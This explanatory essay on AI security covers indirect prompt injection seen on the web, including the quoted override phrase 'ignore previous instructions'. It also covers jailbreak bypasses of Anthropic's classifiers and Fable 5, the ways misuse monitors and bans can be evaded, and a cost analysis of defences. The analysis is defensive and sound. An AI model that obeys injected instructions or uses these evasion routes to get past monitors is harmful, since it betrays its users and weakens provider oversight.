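Indirect influence is easy to miss. Suppose Maya's program sends the contract today if Priya's email sounds urgent and tomorrow otherwise. The message contains nothing from the email, but the email determines when the program sends it. The strictest version also tracks this kind of influence.

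The 0% also depends on precise policies, and complete ones are much harder to write for a real company than for a test. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has not fully mastered the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service, and he is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

If a policy is too strict, Maya has to approve more exceptions, and people who get too many requests may start agreeing to all of them. Experts make this kind of mistake too. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message in 2025 while jet-lagged.

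### What attackers have tried so far

Attackers have started planting instructions on the web, but most that researchers have found are crude. *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes Google's search of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers searched for well-known phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge the matches, and checked the results by hand.

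Many of the planted instructions were pranks, advertising or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, and these looked more like experiments than serious attacks. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many there were, so the increase may be small in absolute terms.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instances. Over half of these tried to disrupt AI systems, for example by making them produce random numbers. Thousands came from site owners who wanted to protect their content or identify bots. Only 13 tried to extract information, such as a system's secret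 instructions.

The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received pages as plain text, which lacks the formatting that shows a line was hidden from human readers. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

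Both searches relied on familiar wording such as "ignore previous instructions", so they were bound to find mostly crude attacks and miss subtle ones that read like an office notice. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, which is how Maya's attacker would reach her. The 1.6% is a poor guide to the risk for agents too, because the models only wrote summaries and had no tools to misuse.

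Some attackers may already be sharing tools. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites but saw no sophisticated campaigns. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases. A simple detector could block most of these cases, but attackers can easily reword the templates.

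More skilful attacks have worked against commercial products. EchoLeak, which researchers disclosed in 2025, could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the victim clicking on anything. Willison lists 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025 in which an AI product was vulnerable to this kind of data theft. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data could leave by. With that fix, an attack could still mislead the model, but the attacker no longer received any data.

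Researchers reported these weaknesses, so the cases are evidence of what attackers could do rather than of actual thefts. But some companies in IBM's breach survey blamed prompt injection for expensive incidents.

### Why developers still train models to resist

Controls can work less well in practice than in theory. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of attacks on agents, tested two controls on an agent's permissions and a set of models trained to resist prompt injection. Only the trained models measurably reduced the success of attacks. One control also cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured. The other used CaMeL's central idea but checked only the agent's commands, so its result does not apply to CaMeL's full design.

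The trained models were versions of Meta SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues defeated 96% of the time. Training can therefore help a lot against ordinary attacks but very little against an attacker who has studied the model.

Suppose that 1,000 emails with hidden instructions reach a company's AI assistants in a year, and that staff who approve outgoing messages catch 80% of the attacks that get past the model.

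| How often the model obeys | Attacks that get past the model | Attacks that also get past staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, as for Fable 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 36.1%, as for GPT-4.1 | 361 | 72 |
| 95%, as in adaptive testing | 950 | 190 |

Choosing the better-trained model prevents 69 of the 72 ordinary attacks that would otherwise succeed, and probably costs the company little extra. But the company depends almost entirely on its staff, or on a rule that blocks the action outright, to stop skilled attackers.

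Training also helps with harm that permissions cannot prevent. A hidden line in an email might make the assistant tell Maya that an unreliable supplier has excellent references. This attack only requires the assistant to read and summarise email, which it must be able to do to be useful. CaMeL would not help much either, because the plan is already to read the email and report on it. Maya could check the summary against the original email, but then the assistant would save her little time.

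Training models to check with the user before sensitive actions could itself be a defence. In the *Learning to Inject* experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which stopped attacks that relied on the model obeying immediately. This would only work if models didn't ask so often that users stopped reading the questions.

Developers have to keep updating this training as attackers find new wording. Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem to "solve" and move on from. Monitoring can show when attackers are making progress. David C recommends logging an agent's failed attempts to use its tools, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. If Maya's assistant tries to open the payroll file while handling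 a newsletter, somebody should investigate.

Maya could also move the payroll file to a folder that the assistant cannot open. This would protect the file whatever the model did, and it would barely inconvenience her because she rarely needs to email it. The contract is harder to protect because sending contracts to customers is part of the assistant's job.

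## Preventing harmful use: refusals or account controls

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to learn how to make a weapon usually has a valid account, and the answer itself can be harmful. Limiting the model's tools, which protects Maya's payroll file, is therefore little help here. The provider (the company that runs the model) can make it refuse such requests more reliably, control who gets an account, monitor use and ban people who misuse the model.

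### The case for relying on account controls

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, argues that a provider could prevent the worst misuse even if its models were no harder to jailbreak than those of the time. Their main example is a small group that wants to build a biological weapon but lacks the expertise. The argument has five premises:

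1. The group needs a lot of help, probably hundreds or thousands of answers, because it keeps getting stuck.
2. The provider can leave the dangerous parts of biology out of its ordinary model's training data. It can offer a separate biology model to people who prove their identity, for example with a passport.
3. Several different AI monitors can check the questions and answers, and pass the most suspicious ones to human experts.
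4. The provider can permanently ban anyone the experts catch, even for an attempted jailbreak, and report suspected terrorists to the police.
5. Banned users can't easily return, so they can't learn by trial and error how to get past the monitors.

If all this holds, the provider can miss most dangerous questions and still be likely to catch the group. Suppose the group has to ask 100 questions and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that all 100 go unnoticed is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the provider catches the group about 99.4% of the time.

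In this example, experts review the most suspicious 0.1% of questions. For a service that receives a million questions a day, that means 1,000 daily reviews. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest charging about five times the normal price for the biology model, partly to pay for these reviews.

If 200 groups tried, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore recommend that the provider shut down the biology model, or make the monitoring much more reliable, once more than three police investigations are open.

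They expect cybercrime to need different treatment. Thousands of people already hack for a living, and a model does damage mainly by making their work cheaper, so the provider might be able to tolerate tens of thousands of harmful answers. But a provider can't easily move hacking skills, which overlap with ordinary programming, into a separate model. The provider may also be unable to ask every customer for a passport, which would make bans easier to evade.

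Strict controls can drive honest customers away too. A commenter on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, the forum version of the essay, imagines a biology student who studies viruses to make vaccines, accidentally triggers a ban and moves to a less careful provider. The commenter suggests paying students who report new jailbreaks, so that some of the people most likely to set off the controls help improve them.

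### Monitors that can be fooled

Greenblatt and Shlegeris were replying to Aidan O'Gara, who had argued in 2023 that robustness research could help prevent catastrophic misuse. O'Gara liked the idea of identity checks and human review, but pointed out that the monitors are also models, so attackers may be able to fool them.

Without reliable monitors, people would have to read every question. If a subscriber pays $20 and asks 300 questions a month, a reviewer who earns $15 an hour and spends 15 seconds on each question would cost $18.75. A monitor that could safely dismiss 99% of the questions would cut the cost of review to about 19 cents.

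The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. O'Gara thought monitors could probably already catch 5% of dangerous questions, but worried that attacks would improve. Greenblatt and Shlegeris agreed that more robust models would help considerably, and doubted only that they were necessary.

The 99.4% figure assumes that the monitors' mistakes are independent, so every question carries a fresh 5% risk of being caught. Suppose that 5% of attackers get caught on their first question, while the other 95% have found a way of asking that never alerts the monitors. The monitors would still have a 5% chance of catching an attacker's first question, but 95% of attackers would get all 100 answers.

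This is why Greenblatt and Shlegeris want to use several kinds of monitor, including some that see only part of a conversation, and to ban attackers without warning. They also propose a test in which experts in biology and language models try to ask roughly 50 dangerous questions without getting caught. The experts could first practise on a copy of the system built from public models, as a real attacker might.

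### How attempts and bans combine

A model that resists jailbreaks makes bans more effective, because an attacker has to make more attempts and each one risks the account. Let n be the average number of attempts needed for one useful answer, and let b be the chance that an attempt leads to a ban before the attacker gets the answer. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting a useful answer before a ban is

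P = (1 − b) / (1 + b(n − 1)),

and the chance of getting k useful answers is Pᵏ.

| Attempts per useful answer (n) | Chance of a ban per attempt (b) | Gets 1 answer | Gets 10 answers | Gets 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 20 | 1% | 83% | 16% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 5% | 49% | 0.08% | under 0.01% |

If an attacker needs 100 answers, a 5% chance of a ban on each attempt will almost always stop them, even if the model never refuses. If the attacker needs only one answer, they succeed about half the time at the same ban rate, even against a model that resists 19 attempts in 20. To cut their chance of success below 1%, the model would have to resist all but about one in 1,900 attempts.

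Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that their plan depends on attackers needing many answers to do serious harm. They say that between 1 and 30 answers could be dangerous, but doubt that so few would help much with a biological weapon. A commenter on the forum version replies that a model better than human experts might give dangerous help in a handful of answers, and would also attract governments, which have far more resources than a small group.

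This objection has become stronger since 2024. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific tasks. A single request can also now start days of work by an agent, so counting requests understates how much help someone is getting, although the provider can still monitor the steps of that work.

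The table's figures also hold only if a ban ends the attack. With n at 20 and b at 5%, an attacker who can open new accounts will lose about one per useful answer. Ten answers would therefore cost about $500 at $50 per account, the most that customers of the Chinese tax-fraud gang paid for a false identity. Prices elsewhere may differ, but the 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude suggest that attackers can obtain accounts in large numbers.

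Attempts are not really independent either. Once someone finds a jailbreak that works reliably, the number of attempts they need, n, falls to nearly 1, and if they publish the jailbreak, n falls for everyone. The provider then has to fix the weakness quickly as well as ban the person who found it.

### Anthropic's classifiers

A provider can also place separate models, called classifiers, around the main one to block harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built. One checks each request before the main model answers. The other checks the answer as it is generated, estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples generated by a language model from a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics.

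Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for real use.

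The testers also found a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A more robust classifier would not have prevented this leak.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on questions about chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% (4.4% according to *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*). It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so it affected chemists more than most users. Anthropic reports that participants in a bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak.

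*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computation. It starts with a probe, a simple formula that uses the main model's internal numbers to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already produced those numbers. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together, and the system combines the probe's and classifier's scores.

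| | Earlier classifiers | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, relative to the earlier classifiers | 100% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.05% |
| Attempts by testers | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious weaknesses found | 13 | 1 |

Cunningham and colleagues count a weakness as serious if exploiting it produces answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions. The fall in computing cost is impressive. Comparing the refusal rate with the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper overstates the improvement, because a later version of the earlier classifiers already refused only 0.073%.

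The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Bounty hunters may also be less capable than the most skilled attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version that the bounty hunters had not fully broken.

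Even so, a weakness this rare would make bans much more useful. With n at 198,000 and only a 0.1% chance of a ban per attempt, an attacker with one account would have about a 0.5% chance of finding the weakness before being banned. An attacker who kept buying accounts would lose about 200 of them, or $10,000 worth at $50 each. That cost would probably deter a lone amateur, but not a government.

### Between robustness and monitoring

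A classifier shares features with both approaches to defence. Like a conventional control, it leaves the main model unchanged, and the provider can update it without retraining that model. But it is itself a model that attackers can fool, so it needs the same kind of training against attacks. The 2026 probe is harder to categorise, because it uses the main model's internal numbers and the provider has to fit it to each new model.

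The same classifier can block an answer or silently report it. Blocking prevents harm at once, but attackers learn that the attempt failed and can try something else. A silent report followed by a ban gives them no immediate feedback, but they may receive harmful answers before anyone acts. Providers can combine the two approaches by blocking clearly dangerous requests and counting how often each account triggers a block.

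Account bans often come late. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, but some of the Russian operators' claims had already spread far enough that officials denied them. A late ban can still limit a campaign that needs months of new material, but it doesn't stop someone from using instructions they have already copied.

### Stronger models for vetted users

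By late 2026 Anthropic was combining classifiers with the kind of vetted access that Greenblatt and Shlegeris had proposed. It sells one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use the first, but classifiers send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The second has fewer restrictions in these fields, and security teams and life scientists can apply for it through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

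If the provider passes a flagged question to a weaker model, an honest user flagged by mistake still gets an answer. When Fable 5 launched, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though it affected most questions about biology and chemistry. Vetting lets the provider relax these limits for people with a good reason to ask. Their accounts then become more valuable to thieves, so the provider still has to monitor them.

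Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. It therefore keeps conversations for 30 days by default, which helps it find attacks spread over many requests but requires customers to give up some privacy.

These arrangements ran into trouble within days of Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department then used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every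 user of both versions. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The shutdown shows why a provider needs identity checks in place before an emergency. Anthropic could not exclude one group of customers because it did not know which customers were in that group. To stop the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

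Anthropic argues that the bypass did little to help attackers, because weaker models could find the same flaws. It has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The scale would help a provider decide which jailbreaks are urgent, although Anthropic has an interest in low scores for jailbreaks of its own models.

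### Models that anyone can download

These controls don't work for open-weight models, because users have no account to suspend and can switch off any classifier. Greenblatt and Shlegeris exclude such models from their plan. They want developers to hold back models that make biological weapons substantially easier to build, at least until society is better protected against them.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data may not be enough for a released model, because users can train it on that knowledge themselves. One commenter on the forum version, who tests models for biological risks, guessed that doing so would take less than 5% of the computing used for the original training. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's plan avoids the problem only if the provider also controls who may retrain its models.

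Downloadable models also limit how much misuse a provider can prevent by restricting its own models. When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer releases its models' parameters, could find them too. Banning someone from Fable 5 would not have stopped them from finding those flaws.

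## How organisations weigh the two

Few companies seem to compare a robust model with conventional controls in the way the break-even formula requires. When researchers interviewed people who build models, most had done nothing specific about adversarial attacks, and some had never heard of them. Those who had done nothing may have rightly judged the risk to be small, or they may have no means of judging it.

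### What practitioners said from 2020 to 2023

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. All 28 considered the security of their AI important, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial attacks. Only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Raff and colleagues describe these six as ready to build robust models, but the staff might equally have worked on conventional controls.

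About nine in ten of the 28 organisations said they lacked the tools to protect their models. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threat and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow already protected models. Because 22 of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, ordinary companies were probably even less prepared.

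For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw their systems and mark where someone might attack. Many confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One said that an evasion attack would require knowing which keys the company used. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious software package. This confusion can lead a company to choose the wrong defence, because guarding its keys does not stop a customer from submitting an altered photograph to fool the model.

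But the interviewees also thought about whole systems, which much of the research neglects. Many described systems in which several models work together and people check some of the data. These checks make attacks harder, though the companies had often introduced them for other reasons.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, 24 of whom said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. Only five described a recognisable attack on a model, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. In one poisoning case, workers labelling training data, who feared that automation would replace them, stalled or sabotaged the work.

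The survey probably overstates how much practitioners know. The researchers recruited partly through online groups, including one for users of a robustness toolkit, and several people declined to take part because they knew too little about the subject.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, avoided this problem by hiring 21 data scientists and engineers through a freelancing site without mentioning security. Nearly half did not know about adversarial attacks, and only one had put a defence in place. The researchers identified three barriers:

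- **Learning.** Employers, clients and courses rarely required any knowledge of these attacks, and the available material was mostly research papers that practitioners found hard to use.
- **Assessing the risk.** Almost nobody tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and nobody monitored one for attacks afterwards.
- **Organisation.** Responsibility was unclear, deadlines were short, and model builders seldom worked with security staff.

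Cost also mattered. An interviewee who worked on military data thought a good defence would take three or four experts and cost millions of dollars a year. Another said a bank would reject a less accurate model because the bank would lose money.

### Small risk or unmeasured risk

Some of these findings suggest that companies have judged the risk soundly. In the 2022 survey, people who dismissed an attack often gave a specific reason. For poisoning, the most common reason was that outsiders could not reach the training data. Respondents who had experienced or expected attacks also reported more defences, which is consistent with companies responding to risk. In their later survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues suggest that concern may be low because outsiders have little access to most models.

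Other findings suggest that companies cannot assess the risk. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees worked for a company that let outsiders query its models, yet believed that an evasion attack would require breaking into its servers. Seven of the 15 people in Bieringer and colleagues' study doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, but they were guessing about people they did not know.

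In the 2022 survey, people who knew more about adversarial attacks also tended to worry about them more. This is some evidence against the idea that low concern comes from understanding the attacks, though people who are already worried may be more inclined to study the subject. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, also found more concern among people with a security background. Their evidence is weak, because they surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, and the link would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for running six tests.

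Both explanations can be true of the same company. A company whose sales forecast takes no input from outsiders is right not to make it robust, even if nobody there has considered the question. A manager can find out which applies by asking for the reason behind the decision. Someone can check the claim that outsiders cannot send the model anything, but not the claim that nobody would bother.

Many organisations seem to have chosen neither defence, which looks more like neglect than sound judgement. Companies that had weighed the two and chosen conventional controls would have those controls in place, but about 60% of organisations in IBM's breach survey did not. Companies that sell security products may be the main exception. Anderson said in 2021 that models elsewhere received "scant security consideration".

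### What changed with language models

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. This includes 40% that repeated the assessment periodically and 24% that did it once. The survey covered 804 executives, academics and officials in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences*. An assessment might consist only of a questionnaire for the supplier, so the increase does not show that more companies test whether their models withstand attacks.

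The share of organisations that named data leaks as their main concern about generative AI rose from 22% to 34%, while the share most concerned about attackers' growing capabilities fell from 47% to 29%.

Employees cause some of these leaks with no attacker involved. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of organisations that run critical infrastructure, found that the most commonly reported incidents involved staff uploading company material to public AI tools. Several participants considered the incidents harmless. A more robust model would not have prevented any of them, but an approved tool with a suitable contract might have.

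Controls also fail when people find them inconvenient. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff who monitor companies for cyberattacks, mentions employees who forwarded data to private email accounts so that they could use ChatGPT despite company rules. Nearly all participants recommended having a language model look up documents before it answers, to reduce invented answers, but only one reported doing this.

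Researchers and companies also differ on how to secure AI agents. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 commercial agent systems and 26 security plugins. They found that researchers pay little attention to the protections companies use, while companies have not adopted the ones researchers favour. They also think existing protections leave users with a poor choice between having to approve too many actions and letting the agent act unsupervised.

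The 2026 studies mostly cover data leaks, suppliers and permissions, while the earlier ones covered evasion and poisoning, so comparing them cannot show whether companies now invest more in robust models.

### Official guidance and legal duties

Official guidance generally recommends that organisations assess their risks first and then combine several kinds of protection. None of the four documents below presents a robust model as a substitute for ordinary security.

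NIST's 2025 guide to adversarial machine learning discusses attacks one by one, along with the defences against each and their limits. For prompt injection, it suggests that designers assume some attacks will succeed and, for example, use several models with different permissions. NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, adapts the six functions of the agency's general cybersecurity framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) to AI, so protecting the model is one task among many.

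Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, most of which are conventional controls. They start with staff awareness and also cover threat assessment, infrastructure, suppliers, testing, monitoring and the safe disposal of data and models. ETSI, a European standards body, based its AI security standard on the code.

The EU's AI Act goes further by creating a legal duty. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It names poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". A company subject to the article cannot ignore evasion, but it can argue that monitoring and human review are suitable measures. The article sets no minimum for robust accuracy.

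The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A company therefore needs to check which date now applies to its system.

### Bug bounties and severity ratings

Software companies often run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. Traditionally, a flaw counts if it lets someone cross a security boundary, for instance by reading another customer's files. An attacker may fool a model without crossing one. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot, for example, gets a forbidden answer, but only in their own account.

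*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle such reports. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The percentages below therefore cannot describe all 264 vendors, and presumably cover only those whose policies address each problem.

| Reported problem | Share of policies that accept it |
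|---|---|
| Breach of an ordinary security goal | 91% |
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Evasion | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 27% |
| Invented answers | 17% |

Vendors are most willing to accept problems that resemble theft or a break-in. Going by the figure for evasion, many also accept reports of a fooled model, though without committing to a high payment or a quick repair. A company that excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty may still run a separate programme for them, as Anthropic has done.

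Piao and colleagues describe two views of what should count as a flaw. One is that only the result matters, so a command that leaks private data exposes a flaw whether it targets a database or a language model. The other is that AI flaws need their own rules, because they come from patterns the model learned and developers may not be able to fix them as they would faulty code. The first view works well for prompt injection that steals a file, but it can leave out cases where a model only makes an expensive mistake.

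Severity ratings can overlook a model's mistakes. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale for software flaws, runs from 0 to 10 and measures harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw that affects none of the three gets a score of 0. Suppose a customer finds that a sticker on a dented car door makes an insurer's model overestimate the repair by $500. If the insurer decides that the system's integrity is intact because nobody altered its data or software, the flaw gets a 0, however many customers use the trick. The insurer should therefore rank reports of such flaws by expected loss as well as technical severity.

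### A worked example: an insurer's damage photographs

Raff and colleagues recommend early action for governments and their suppliers, organisations where a successful attack would pay the attacker very well, and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They advise these organisations to assess the risk to each model, make the models at highest risk more robust, and reduce risk through changes outside the models.

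A hypothetical car insurer uses a model to assess photographs of damage and automatically pays claims below $2,000. It pays 100,000 such claims a year, and a fraudulent one costs it $1,500 on average. As a financial company, it might be among the early investors in defences against adversarial attacks, but the payment limit keeps the reward for each attack low.

The insurer has one model that forecasts how many customers will call, one that sorts incoming letters, and one that analyses the photographs. Only the photograph model lets an outsider's input trigger a payment. The insurer adapted it from a public image model and retrains it every quarter on paid claims. Attackers could guess which public model the insurer used.

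**Attackers' goals.** A dishonest customer wants money for damage that is old or belongs to another car. A dishonest garage wants higher estimates, and because it submits hundreds of photographs a year, it can learn what raises them. The garage's inflated claims could also poison the model, making it overestimate repair costs.

**Cheapest route.** A model trained to withstand tiny pixel changes would not block the easiest frauds.

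| Route | What it takes | Would the robust model stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming for old damage | A photograph of the customer's own car | No, the damage is real |
| Borrowing a photograph of another car | A few minutes | No, the damage is real |
| Adding damage with an image generator | A few minutes | Probably not |
| Computing small changes to the pixels | A substitute model and repeated attempts | Often |

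The insurer already requires claimants to have a policy and a bank account in their own name, so anyone it catches cannot easily return under a new identity. Staff also assess every claim of $2,000 or more.

Staff investigate a random sample of 3,000 automatic payments, inspecting the car where necessary. They find 12 frauds: eight used borrowed photographs and four claimed for old damage. At that rate, the insurer pays about 400 fraudulent claims a year, worth $600,000. Because the sample contains only 12 frauds, the true annual loss could plausibly be anywhere from about $310,000 to $1.05 million.

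Staff find no computed attacks. The 95% upper limit is therefore 0.1% of claims, or 100 a year, worth $150,000.

The insurer is considering two measures. It could search earlier claims for matching pictures and require customers to take new ones inside its app, which it expects would stop three-quarters of the fraud that uses borrowed photographs. Or it could train a robust model that stops 70% of computed attacks but misjudges another 5% of honest claims, each of which costs $10 in staff time.

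| Measure | Yearly cost | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| App photographs and image search | $60,000 to run, plus $40,000 in inconvenience to customers | $300,000 |
| Robust model | $80,000 in extra training, plus $50,000 in errors on honest claims | At most $105,000 |

The first measure leaves the insurer $200,000 a year better off. The insurer would lose at least $25,000 a year on the robust model, even at the highest rate of computed attacks consistent with the audit.

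But if staff recognise only half of the computed attacks, the limit is 200 claims, and the robust model could save up to $210,000, more than it costs. Before rejecting the model, the insurer should slip some altered photographs into the audit and count how many its staff recognise.

The insurer could also photograph every car when a policy starts, which would expose most claims for old damage. But if 300,000 customers each spent five minutes on this, it would take 25,000 hours of their time. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $500,000, and the photographs would prevent at most $200,000 of fraud.

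Raff and colleagues note that developers can often build a stronger defence at lower cost by using what they know about the particular problem. Here, the insurer could ask for three photographs from different angles and send the claim to a person if the estimates disagree. If a computed change has an independent 50% chance of fooling the model on each photograph, it has only a 12.5% chance of fooling it on all three. To limit poisoning, the insurer could keep a garage's claims out of the training data until someone has inspected a sample of its repairs.

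European law probably would not change the choice. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not car damage assessment.

**Events that would reopen the decision.** The insurer should repeat the assessment if any of these things happens:

- It raises the limit for automatic payment to $20,000. If the average fraud also grew tenfold, the most a robust model could save would rise to about $1 million a year.
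- Someone steals the model, or the insurer installs it on customers' phones. Attackers could then study it and test photographs without submitting claims.
- It sells the model to other insurers. It would then supply part of their products, and a single successful method could be used against all of them.
- An audit finds a computed attack. One case in 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 157 claims a year, and the most a robust model could save to about $165,000, which is more than it costs.
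- AI agents learn to compute such attacks cheaply, which the insurer can test whenever it retrains the model.
- A language model starts reading claimants' letters and approving payments, which would expose the insurer to prompt injection.

Somebody has to be responsible for watching for these events. Only one of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed reported having a team responsible for handling attacks on models.
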